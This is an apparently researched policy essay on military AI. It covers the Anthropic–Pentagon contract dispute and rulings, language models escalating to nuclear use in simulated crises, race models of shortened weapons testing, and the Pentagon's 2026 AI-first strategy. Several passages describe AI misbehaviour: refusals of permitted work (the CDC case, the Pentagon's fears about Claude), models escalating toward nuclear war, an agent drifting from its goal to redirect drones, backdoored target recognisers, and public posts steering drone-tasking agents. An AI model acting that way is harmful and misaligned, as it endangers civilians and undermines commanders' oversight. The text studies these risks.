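When the war began, the Pentagon was already removing Claude. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute grew. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth required a similar clause in Pentagon AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

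Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. The same day, Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the law he cited to address cases in which an adversary might sabotage a national security system.

The Pentagon's case is partly about accountability for military decisions. Commanders act under the law and elected leaders, but a private company does not when it decides which lawful missions its product will support. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in March that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box "controlled by a hostile party". He also said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time to request an exception to its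 limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who have to plan around its product.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Michael that the company's limits came from knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company accepts that the military makes military decisions, but rejects any obligation to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe.

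On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing, and misused the supply-chain law. She also found, more importantly for human control, that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The limits on use exist only in the contract. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

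The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case under a different statute. It voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The majority did not question the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives.

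The two rulings conflict less on the technology than the headlines suggest, because Anthropic can have no switch for its current model and still train refusals into the next one. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of the second problem when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the issue. Nobody alleged sabotage, but a military staff that got such a refusal during an attack would lose a tool it had planned to use, whatever the motive.

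On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The exclusion stands for now, but two days after that filing Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

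The two sides say similar things about autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So their dispute is mainly over who may set the limits and who may later change them.

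The Pentagon is right that a military needs to know before a mission what its software will refuse. Testing each model and keeping a second supplier would meet much of that need, and Michael has said the department will never again depend on a single supplier. Anthropic is right that a warning about reliability deserves an answer on the merits, because a commander who overrides it without evidence is less able to foresee what the system will do. Even so, a contract is not an effective safeguard in battle, because a supplier that cannot see how the customer uses its model cannot tell when the customer breaks the agreement.

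### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

To learn what advice such models might give, researchers have had them play leaders in invented crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models act for fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, some built up arms against one another, and a few runs ended in nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with how the scenario was framed.

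Payne (2026) built a longer game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the 30 possible actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced learned of it.

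The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Tactical use means using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and strategic war means a full nuclear exchange.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

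No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details.

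The last column of the table needs care because it represents only three cases. Each model played 14 sides in all, counting both sides of the game against itself. Gemini chose all-out war once. In GPT-5.2's two cases, it had chosen a lesser step, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into full war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne nevertheless describes GPT as willing to go that far, and points out that both games ended before either side could react to the accident. Claude's zero is also weak evidence, because by the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, 14 sides without all-out war still allow a true rate of up to about 19%.

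War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the nearest thing to a replication, which had a different result. The experiment placed Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute, in a crisis. The experimenters expected escalation because of the earlier studies, but the two sides avoided war, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own agendas in both versions. Payne's scenarios instead gave leaders set temperaments, high stakes and often a deadline, and every one of his games produced a winner. The experimenters next gave Red an explicit objective, evidently because they suspected that goals mattered.

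A test's design can strongly influence whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium", only one has nuclear weapons, and launching them is always the winning move. A model that recommends a launch there may simply have understood the rules. But according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended it far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English, even though the rules were the same.

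### From simulated play to real advice

Games like these can show that a model can recommend a nuclear strike, and that a deadline or a change of language can alter its recommendation. They cannot show how often it would recommend one to a real staff. Payne's models played heads of state with authority to act, whereas a military adviser answers questions from people who can disagree. No humans played his game, so it does not show whether people given the same roles and victory conditions would have escalated less. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises as evidence of a "pronounced escalation bias" in leading models when time is short. That describes GPT-5.2 in Payne's tournament, but Claude's median peak escalation was about the same with or without a deadline.

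The sensitivity to wording is the finding most likely to carry over to real planning, because it appeared in several designs and doesn't depend on anyone playing a president. A staff can easily test for it by asking its system the same question ten times, with and without a deadline and with the two sides' names swapped. If the recommended option changes when the facts have not, the commander can learn little about the crisis from the recommendation. Ten identical answers would not prove the advice sound, since all ten might draw on the same false report.

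To learn how a model affects real decisions, experimenters would need to include officers in the tests. They could adapt the planted-error exercise by deliberately making some of the model's advice too aggressive, then measure how much that advice changed the officers' final orders. This effect matters more to human control than what the model chooses on its own.

### Agents and the nuclear decision

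A model that only writes summaries needs a person to carry out a bad idea, but an agent may be able to carry it out without one. Judge Lin recorded as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little or no supervision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to favour easily confirmed targets over more important ones. An agent with a goal like that might move surveillance drones away from a target that is harder to confirm, and each of its requests could look reasonable by itself.

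In battle management, human control depends largely on what an agent is permitted to do. An agent that can read sensor reports but cannot assign aircraft can still mislead an officer. If an agent reads public posts and can also task drones, a stranger's post can influence where the drones go. Separate software should enforce the limits on an agent's permissions, because instructing the model to stay within them does not guarantee that it will. Directive 3000.09 offers little help because it covers weapons, not the systems that advise on their use.

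Governments have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements, and neither set up a way to check compliance. Governments also have a motive to break them. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control.

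The word "informing" is the part of the 2022 pledge that matters most for language models. The American and Chinese presidents referred only to the decision itself. A leader could keep full control of that decision but make it after reading a machine-written summary of a missile warning that left out the words "single sensor, low confidence".

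## Why competition can shorten testing

A military that tests a targeting model for another six months has to wait that long to use it. If a rival fields a similar system in the meantime, the military may lose battles or bargaining power, so officials may cut the tests short even if they think the tests are worthwhile. A simple game-theoretic model shows when they would do so.

### Two states and one decision

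States A and B are about to field the same kind of system, and each can test it fully or shorten the tests to field it early. If only one state shortens its tests, it gains 4 and the other loses 4. If both do, neither gains on the other. Each state that shortens its tests also has an expected loss of 3 from accidents, which could mean a 10% chance of an accident with a loss of 30. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

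| | B tests fully | B shortens testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| A shortens testing | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B tests fully, A gets 1 by shortening testing and 0 by testing fully. If B shortens testing, A gets −3 by doing the same and −4 by testing fully. Shortening is therefore A's best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma: both get −3 when they could have had 0. A mutual promise to test fully would not hold by itself, because each state does better by breaking it.

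Now raise the expected accident cost to 5. Shortening gives A −1 instead of 0 if B tests fully, and −5 instead of −4 if B shortens. Full testing is now best for both, without any treaty. The general rule is:

a state shortens testing if: accident cost it bears < advantage of speed

That rule does not include harm to others. Suppose each hurried system also does 6 units of harm to the other state's civilians. Both states now end at −9, but they still shorten testing, because the harm A suffers depends only on what B does. Harm to a third country is also left out, unless the government cares about it or someone penalizes the government for it. Something similar can happen inside a government. If an accident would do 5 units of harm to the country, but the official who approves fielding expects to answer for only 3 of them, she will decide as though the harm were 3.

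### Models of a technology race

The game allows only two levels of testing and leaves out skill, luck and secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a fuller model, designed for a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

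Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. At the point where a further cut gains nothing:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the two teams' enmity reduces the risk to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because the score then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

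Giving teams more information can raise or lower the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of 0% if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. With milder enmity, openness can be safer than secrecy. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

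In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead))

A's lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that know each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close, and the second effect is stronger when small leads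 decide the race.

A race can also be modelled so that the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This fits military software better, since both sides usually field something. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. If neither state knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum, splitting responsibility for safety equally can halve the level of safety both choose. Caution also depends on who the rival is. If democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, a democracy will still take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

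The historical examples give these results only limited support. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a program, but Emery-Xu and colleagues do not document any safety tests that the missile builders skipped. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a more relevant example. Its scientists pressed on because they feared a German bomb, despite Edward Teller's worry that a test might ignite the atmosphere. But the article also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so by then something other than the race with Germany must have been driving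 it.

For most military software, the stakes are much smaller than in these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter or tank, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. A program that recognises vehicles is much more like a new tank than the first atomic bomb. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, also finds limits to the danger, concluding that a lagging state in a moderate rivalry does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

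The military case is more worrying in another way, because a team in these models suffers the whole of any disaster it causes, while a faulty targeting system may mainly kill foreign civilians. The models also assume that more safety means less performance. That is only partly true of weapons, because a drone that attacks the wrong truck has also failed to attack the right one. The models are useful for seeing which conditions make corner-cutting more tempting, but their percentages are not a sound basis for predicting accidents with a real weapon.

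### Danzig on superiority and accidents

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a broader argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that it is not the same as security. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks but does nothing to prevent accidents. Rivals also copy new technology soon after it appears, often with weaker and less well-funded safety standards. A country that pushes ahead therefore increases its exposure to other people's accidents as well as its own. In the two-state game, the gain of 4 lasts only until the rival catches up, and both states then score −3.

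Danzig also doubts how much full testing can achieve. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he argued that carmakers can try self-driving cars on public roads, but a military cannot reproduce what an enemy will do. He wants designers to plan for failure and the United States to work with its opponents on accident reporting and common contingency plans. His report reproduces a checklist that IARPA's director used before starting new programs. One item is whether the agency would regret having developed a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

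Danzig's argument is weak here because, by the report's own account, nobody can reliably estimate these risks. In the two-state game, the better choice when the loss from an accident is 3 is the opposite of the better choice when it is 5, and an official cannot use Danzig's argument to determine which number applies to a particular system.

By July 2025 Danzig was urging speed, at least in cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says that moving first with AI brings an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Moving first to patch software fits his earlier warning, since a military that fixes its own systems before anyone attacks them becomes safer without threatening anybody. But he also counts planting exploits in an opponent's systems as a benefit of moving first, which is harder to reconcile with the 2018 report because a rival could do the same.

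### Scharre on the arms-race label

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "AI arms race" but shares the worry about testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year and arms-race growth at more than 10%. One estimate put Pentagon spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre gave a figure of roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology best.

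Scharre is right about the label under that definition, at least for those years, though both figures predate the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy of becoming an "AI-first" force. But spending is a poor measure of whether militaries are rushing tests, because skipping tests saves money. Scharre himself warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries field accident-prone systems to get ahead of competitors. He says that just believing in a race could have this effect, and he advises governments to stop talking about one.

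Whether that advice would work depends on the payoffs. In the two-state game, reassurance changes nothing, because shortening is the better choice even against a rival that tests fully. But suppose being ahead is worth only 2, while being behind still means a loss of 4 and the accident loss is 3. Against a rival that tests fully, shortening now gives 2 − 3 = −1, so full testing is better. Against a rival that shortens, testing fully gives −4 and shortening gives −3. Each state therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. A government that believes talk of a race will shorten its tests, but credible evidence that the rival is testing fully could change its decision. Scharre's proposals for openness about test procedures and visible investment in testing make most sense in this version of the game.

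His best example of shortened testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a descending rotor can lose lift. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The case shows that a military will cut tests it knows it should run, but the pressure the manager described came from the budget rather than from a foreign rival.

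### Reliability and the cost of delay

Sceptics of the race argument point out that soldiers do not want weapons that fail. Scharre acknowledges strong institutional pressure for robust equipment, and in the Rodriguez interview he describes healthy scepticism about AI among senior officers. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives an example from his time as an Army aviation officer. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but some units deployed without the drones because they had more reliable aircraft for the job.

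The rejection took a long time to reach the people in charge. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and it kept the program until 2025. Soldiers can also reject equipment only for the failures they see. They will stop using a drone that keeps breaking down, but a recogniser with a backdoor may work perfectly until the enemy shows it the trigger. If a model mistakes farm trucks for launchers and nobody visits the site afterwards, the unit may count its errors as successes.

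Militaries also tolerate considerable risk to their own people. According to Scharre, accidents caused nearly 32% of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Militaries do demand reliability, but this protects the mission better than it protects bystanders, and it works poorly against rare or hidden faults.

Another objection is that slowness is the more common problem. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator program would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, and two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main reason. Scharre replies that a slow program can still rush steps that it shouldn't. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A long delay is therefore poor evidence of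 thorough testing.

Militaries have a reason to field AI quickly even without an arms race. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though the strikes remain imprecise. At those rates, getting ten drones to their targets takes 50 to 100 launches without the software and 13 to 15 with it. A brigade that waits a year for more tests may lose people the software could have saved.

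Delay can also weaken deterrence. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the United States developed precision weapons and stealth in the 1970s and 1980s to threaten massed Soviet armour without relying on nuclear threats that had become less believable. Those weapons proved effective in the 1991 Gulf War. Steckler warns that if a military waits for a major war, it may not have time to build factories, retrain its troops and rewrite its doctrine.

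The two-state game can include this cost. Let a be the advantage of speed, c the accident cost from short testing, and d the cost of delay that a state pays for full testing whatever its rival does. Shortening is then each state's best choice if c < a + d. But both states are worse off for having shortened only if c is also greater than d. So competition is a trap only when:

d < c < a + d

With a = 4, c = 3 and a loss from delay of d = 1, both states end up at −3, when full testing by both would have left them at −1. If d = 4, full testing would leave both at −4, so the states are right to shorten it. That judgment holds for people outside the two militaries only if c includes the harm to them. Supporters of faster fielding are in effect claiming that d is larger than c, which could well be true of navigation software but false of software that picks targets in a city.

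Steckler wants faster adoption but would keep most of the testing. He argues that cutting it drastically could discourage adoption, because trust in AI systems will determine how widely troops use them. He would modernise testing and fund more test environments and red teams. This would reduce the conflict between speed and safety, since a test that takes two weeks instead of six months lowers d without raising c.

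### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If foreign competition shortens testing, test cuts should follow news of a rival's progress and be larger where the rival seems close. If budgets and careers are the cause, they should cluster before funding decisions and program reviews. Investigators compared planned and completed tests for the V-22. They could check these explanations by doing the same across many programs and recording when and why managers dropped each test. They would have to look beyond the stated reasons, because a manager worried about funding could cite competition with China instead.

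*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces software's part in military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop it. Such flaws could cause accidents even in programs that ran every planned test. If accident rates are similar whether or not managers shortened the tests, restoring the tests would achieve little, and the money should go into better development. Any comparison of these rates must account for the difficulty of each system, since managers may cut the most tests where they expect the fewest problems.

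The claim about reliability would gain support if units stopped using faulty systems and the military then ordered fewer of them. The Shadow case suggests that units do stop using faulty systems, but the Army took about a decade to act. A planted-error exercise like the one for target reviewers would show whether units also notice hidden faults.

A military could weigh faster fielding against the risk of accidents by giving a new system to some randomly chosen brigades several months before the others. It could then compare casualties, mission results and accidents, including harm to civilians that someone outside the unit has investigated. A trial in a few brigades over a few months would probably miss rare disasters, so it would estimate the harm from delay better than the harm from accidents.

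These works contain no such comparison. Foreign competition is still a plausible cause of shortened testing, especially in wartime, when the harm from delay is obvious and commanders can see the enemy's new weapons. The Pentagon's recent changes to testing, described in the next section, would be a good place to look for this effect, provided investigators can find out which tests programs dropped and what program managers knew about rivals at the time.

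## How fast fielding has changed testing and oversight

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page strategy telling the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race and tells officials to act as if the country were at war. In terms of the two-state game, it assumes that delay does more harm than accidents, but it doesn't estimate the harm from either.

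### What the strategy orders

Its best-known sentence says the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend, and in that sense Hegseth is accepting software that sometimes does the wrong thing. But he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a speech from the same month in which he used almost the same words just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". This second meaning would be less alarming about the software itself, but the offices that test the software are among those whose agreement he would do without.

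Another clause requires the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI policy, to arrange deliveries so that troops can have the latest models within 30 days of public release. Although the clause does not oblige every unit to switch models on day 30, it makes the schedule a primary criterion for choosing suppliers, so a company that wants more time for military tests is at a disadvantage. The same schedule applies to a model that drafts emails and one that summarises intelligence for a strike.

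In June, a presidential memorandum repeated the one-month deadline, according to War on the Rocks. In May, the Pentagon had raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company releases three models a year, testers will receive a new one about every two weeks.

The clause on "blockers" is more ambiguous than most accounts suggest. It tells officials to eliminate blockers "to" data sharing, security approvals, test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Read literally, the first part asks for fewer obstacles to testing, which testers would welcome, but the last words treat everything on the list, including testing, as an obstacle to fielding. Hegseth's speech has the same ambiguity. He says the department now treats barriers to the same activities as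 "operational risks", according to *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the Pentagon's own account by Lopez.

The clause's effect will depend more on how officials use it than on its grammar. Under the strategy, a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the board and, since August 2025, has also supervised the Chief Digital and AI Office. The same official therefore oversees the office that must speed up AI, the division that promotes its responsible use, and the board that can waive the checks.

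The strategy also changes what program managers get credit for. It requires monthly reports on deployment speed, ranks projects by speed and impact, and bases future funding mainly on measures of use and effect on missions. It includes no measure of wrong outputs. A headquarters that approves every recommendation from its targeting software would score well on use. Measures of "mission impact" could capture the errors, but only if someone investigates what the strikes hit.

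Two provisions on data affect the risk of corruption. Any cleared person with a valid purpose can get department data, and an office that refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Wider access should help developers and testers, but it also produces more copies, and each copy needs its own record of changes if anyone is to trace a bad example later. A project called Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", which leaves little time to check whether the enemy staged what the sensors recorded.

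### What the board cannot waive

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after rifles jammed in Vietnam and an Army anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Federal law bars most major weapon programs from entering full production until they complete operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. Neither the board nor Hegseth has power over that requirement.

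The law is much weaker outside the major programs. The Pentagon increasingly uses a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. These programs fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate, and some DOT&E staff fear that the services could choose this route to avoid tests, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A language model bought as a service is even less likely to count as a major weapon program. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than statute, and the January strategy does not exempt the directive from the board's authority.

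Congress tried to fill part of this gap in its defense act for fiscal year 2026. It authorised a sandbox for testing AI, a team drawn from several offices to evaluate models, and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. War on the Rocks reports that by August the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them. The department had also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects, so the delays affected more than safeguards.

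### The department's reasons

The strongest evidence for Hegseth's complaint comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and is one of his department's main critics. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major program to deliver a first capability at more than 12 years. Security approval for software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. If a supplier updates its model every four months, the approved version may be three or four releases old, and troops may still encounter errors that newer releases have fixed.

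Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the extra risk is financial. A military that funds ten quick prototypes and abandons eight has wasted money, but its soldiers get two useful systems sooner. But if it skips a test, any flaw the test would have found goes into the field with the system, and the acquisition risk becomes an operational risk for both soldiers and people near the target.

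Better tests could also save time. In December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon policy mostly did not provide for involving testers early or testing in small, repeated rounds, especially for the programs that receive most of the money. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress wrote that the services had carried out none of them by August 2026.

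According to GAO, 18 of the 40 middle-tier programs that began between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. Nine had several such technologies and made little progress in developing them. These figures don't support blaming testers for most of the delay, because waiving tests does not make immature technology work.

War on the Rocks proposes speeding up security approval while keeping a separate check of the model's abilities. The two reviews cover different risks, since software can be safe for its host network and still mistake a farm truck for a launcher. This seems a better response to the delays than a general power to waive requirements, but it needs people who can do the second review.

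### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some back after 60 days. According to the memo, an internal review had found redundant work that no law required, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

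Reports of the size of the cut range from about half to three-quarters, mainly because they start from different counts. An official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked there before the cut, 82 of them civilians. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, which presumably included vacancies. Some staff later returned or joined, bringing the total to 45 positions by September 2025. The percentages and the ratio in the last row are calculated from these figures.

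| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, as ordered in May 2025 | 126 | 30 | −76% |
| Civilian posts, with the partial recovery by September 2025 | 126 | 45 | −64% |
| People in the office, against the memo's limit of 30 civilians and 15 military | 94 | 45 | −52% |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | −35% |
| Programs per civilian post, after the recovery | 2.1 | 3.8 | +83% |

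Some of the 92 programs removed from the oversight list had finished their tests, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programs for the previous four years, so ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the whole drop. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told the auditors that they now had more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Staff also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the contract to manage the database had stopped. The office gained new units for cyber and space but lost the directorate that covered emerging technologies.

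The auditors identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon passing through testing undetected. Finding such a case would take staff with time to look, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that the smaller office is coping. Supporters of the cuts could fairly reply that nobody has shown that the larger office caught enough faults to justify its cost. A Pentagon report on the effects of the cuts could have helped settle this. Congress demanded one within 60 days of passing its 2026 budget, but the Pentagon had not delivered it by May.

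### Ten AI projects

Many AI tools never reach DOT&E's list, so the teams that build them are the first to check them. Since 2021 those teams have had six "responsible AI" tenets as guidance on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how far the department has put them into practice.

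GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 projects, including target recognition and tools for tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

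These answers are useful warnings, but they can't be generalized to the 378 AI uses that the department reported in February, because GAO selected the projects and the officials were describing their own work. Even if the 10 had been a random sample, three out of 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. "Don't know" means that the official building the system has not planned around the data that monitoring needs, though someone may still monitor it.

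There are few central staff to help these teams. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts as of February 2026, and officials said it was unlikely to fill more during a restructuring. The Pentagon set itself 64 tasks in 2022 to put the tenets into practice, and 29 were incomplete in April, Military Times reports. A council that brings together the services and agencies to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components told GAO they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

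The division was understaffed before Hegseth's strategy. It got permission to hire 10 people in 2023, and the council stopped meeting under the previous administration. The strategy increased the division's workload without giving it more staff. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report.

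### A command that will test in combat

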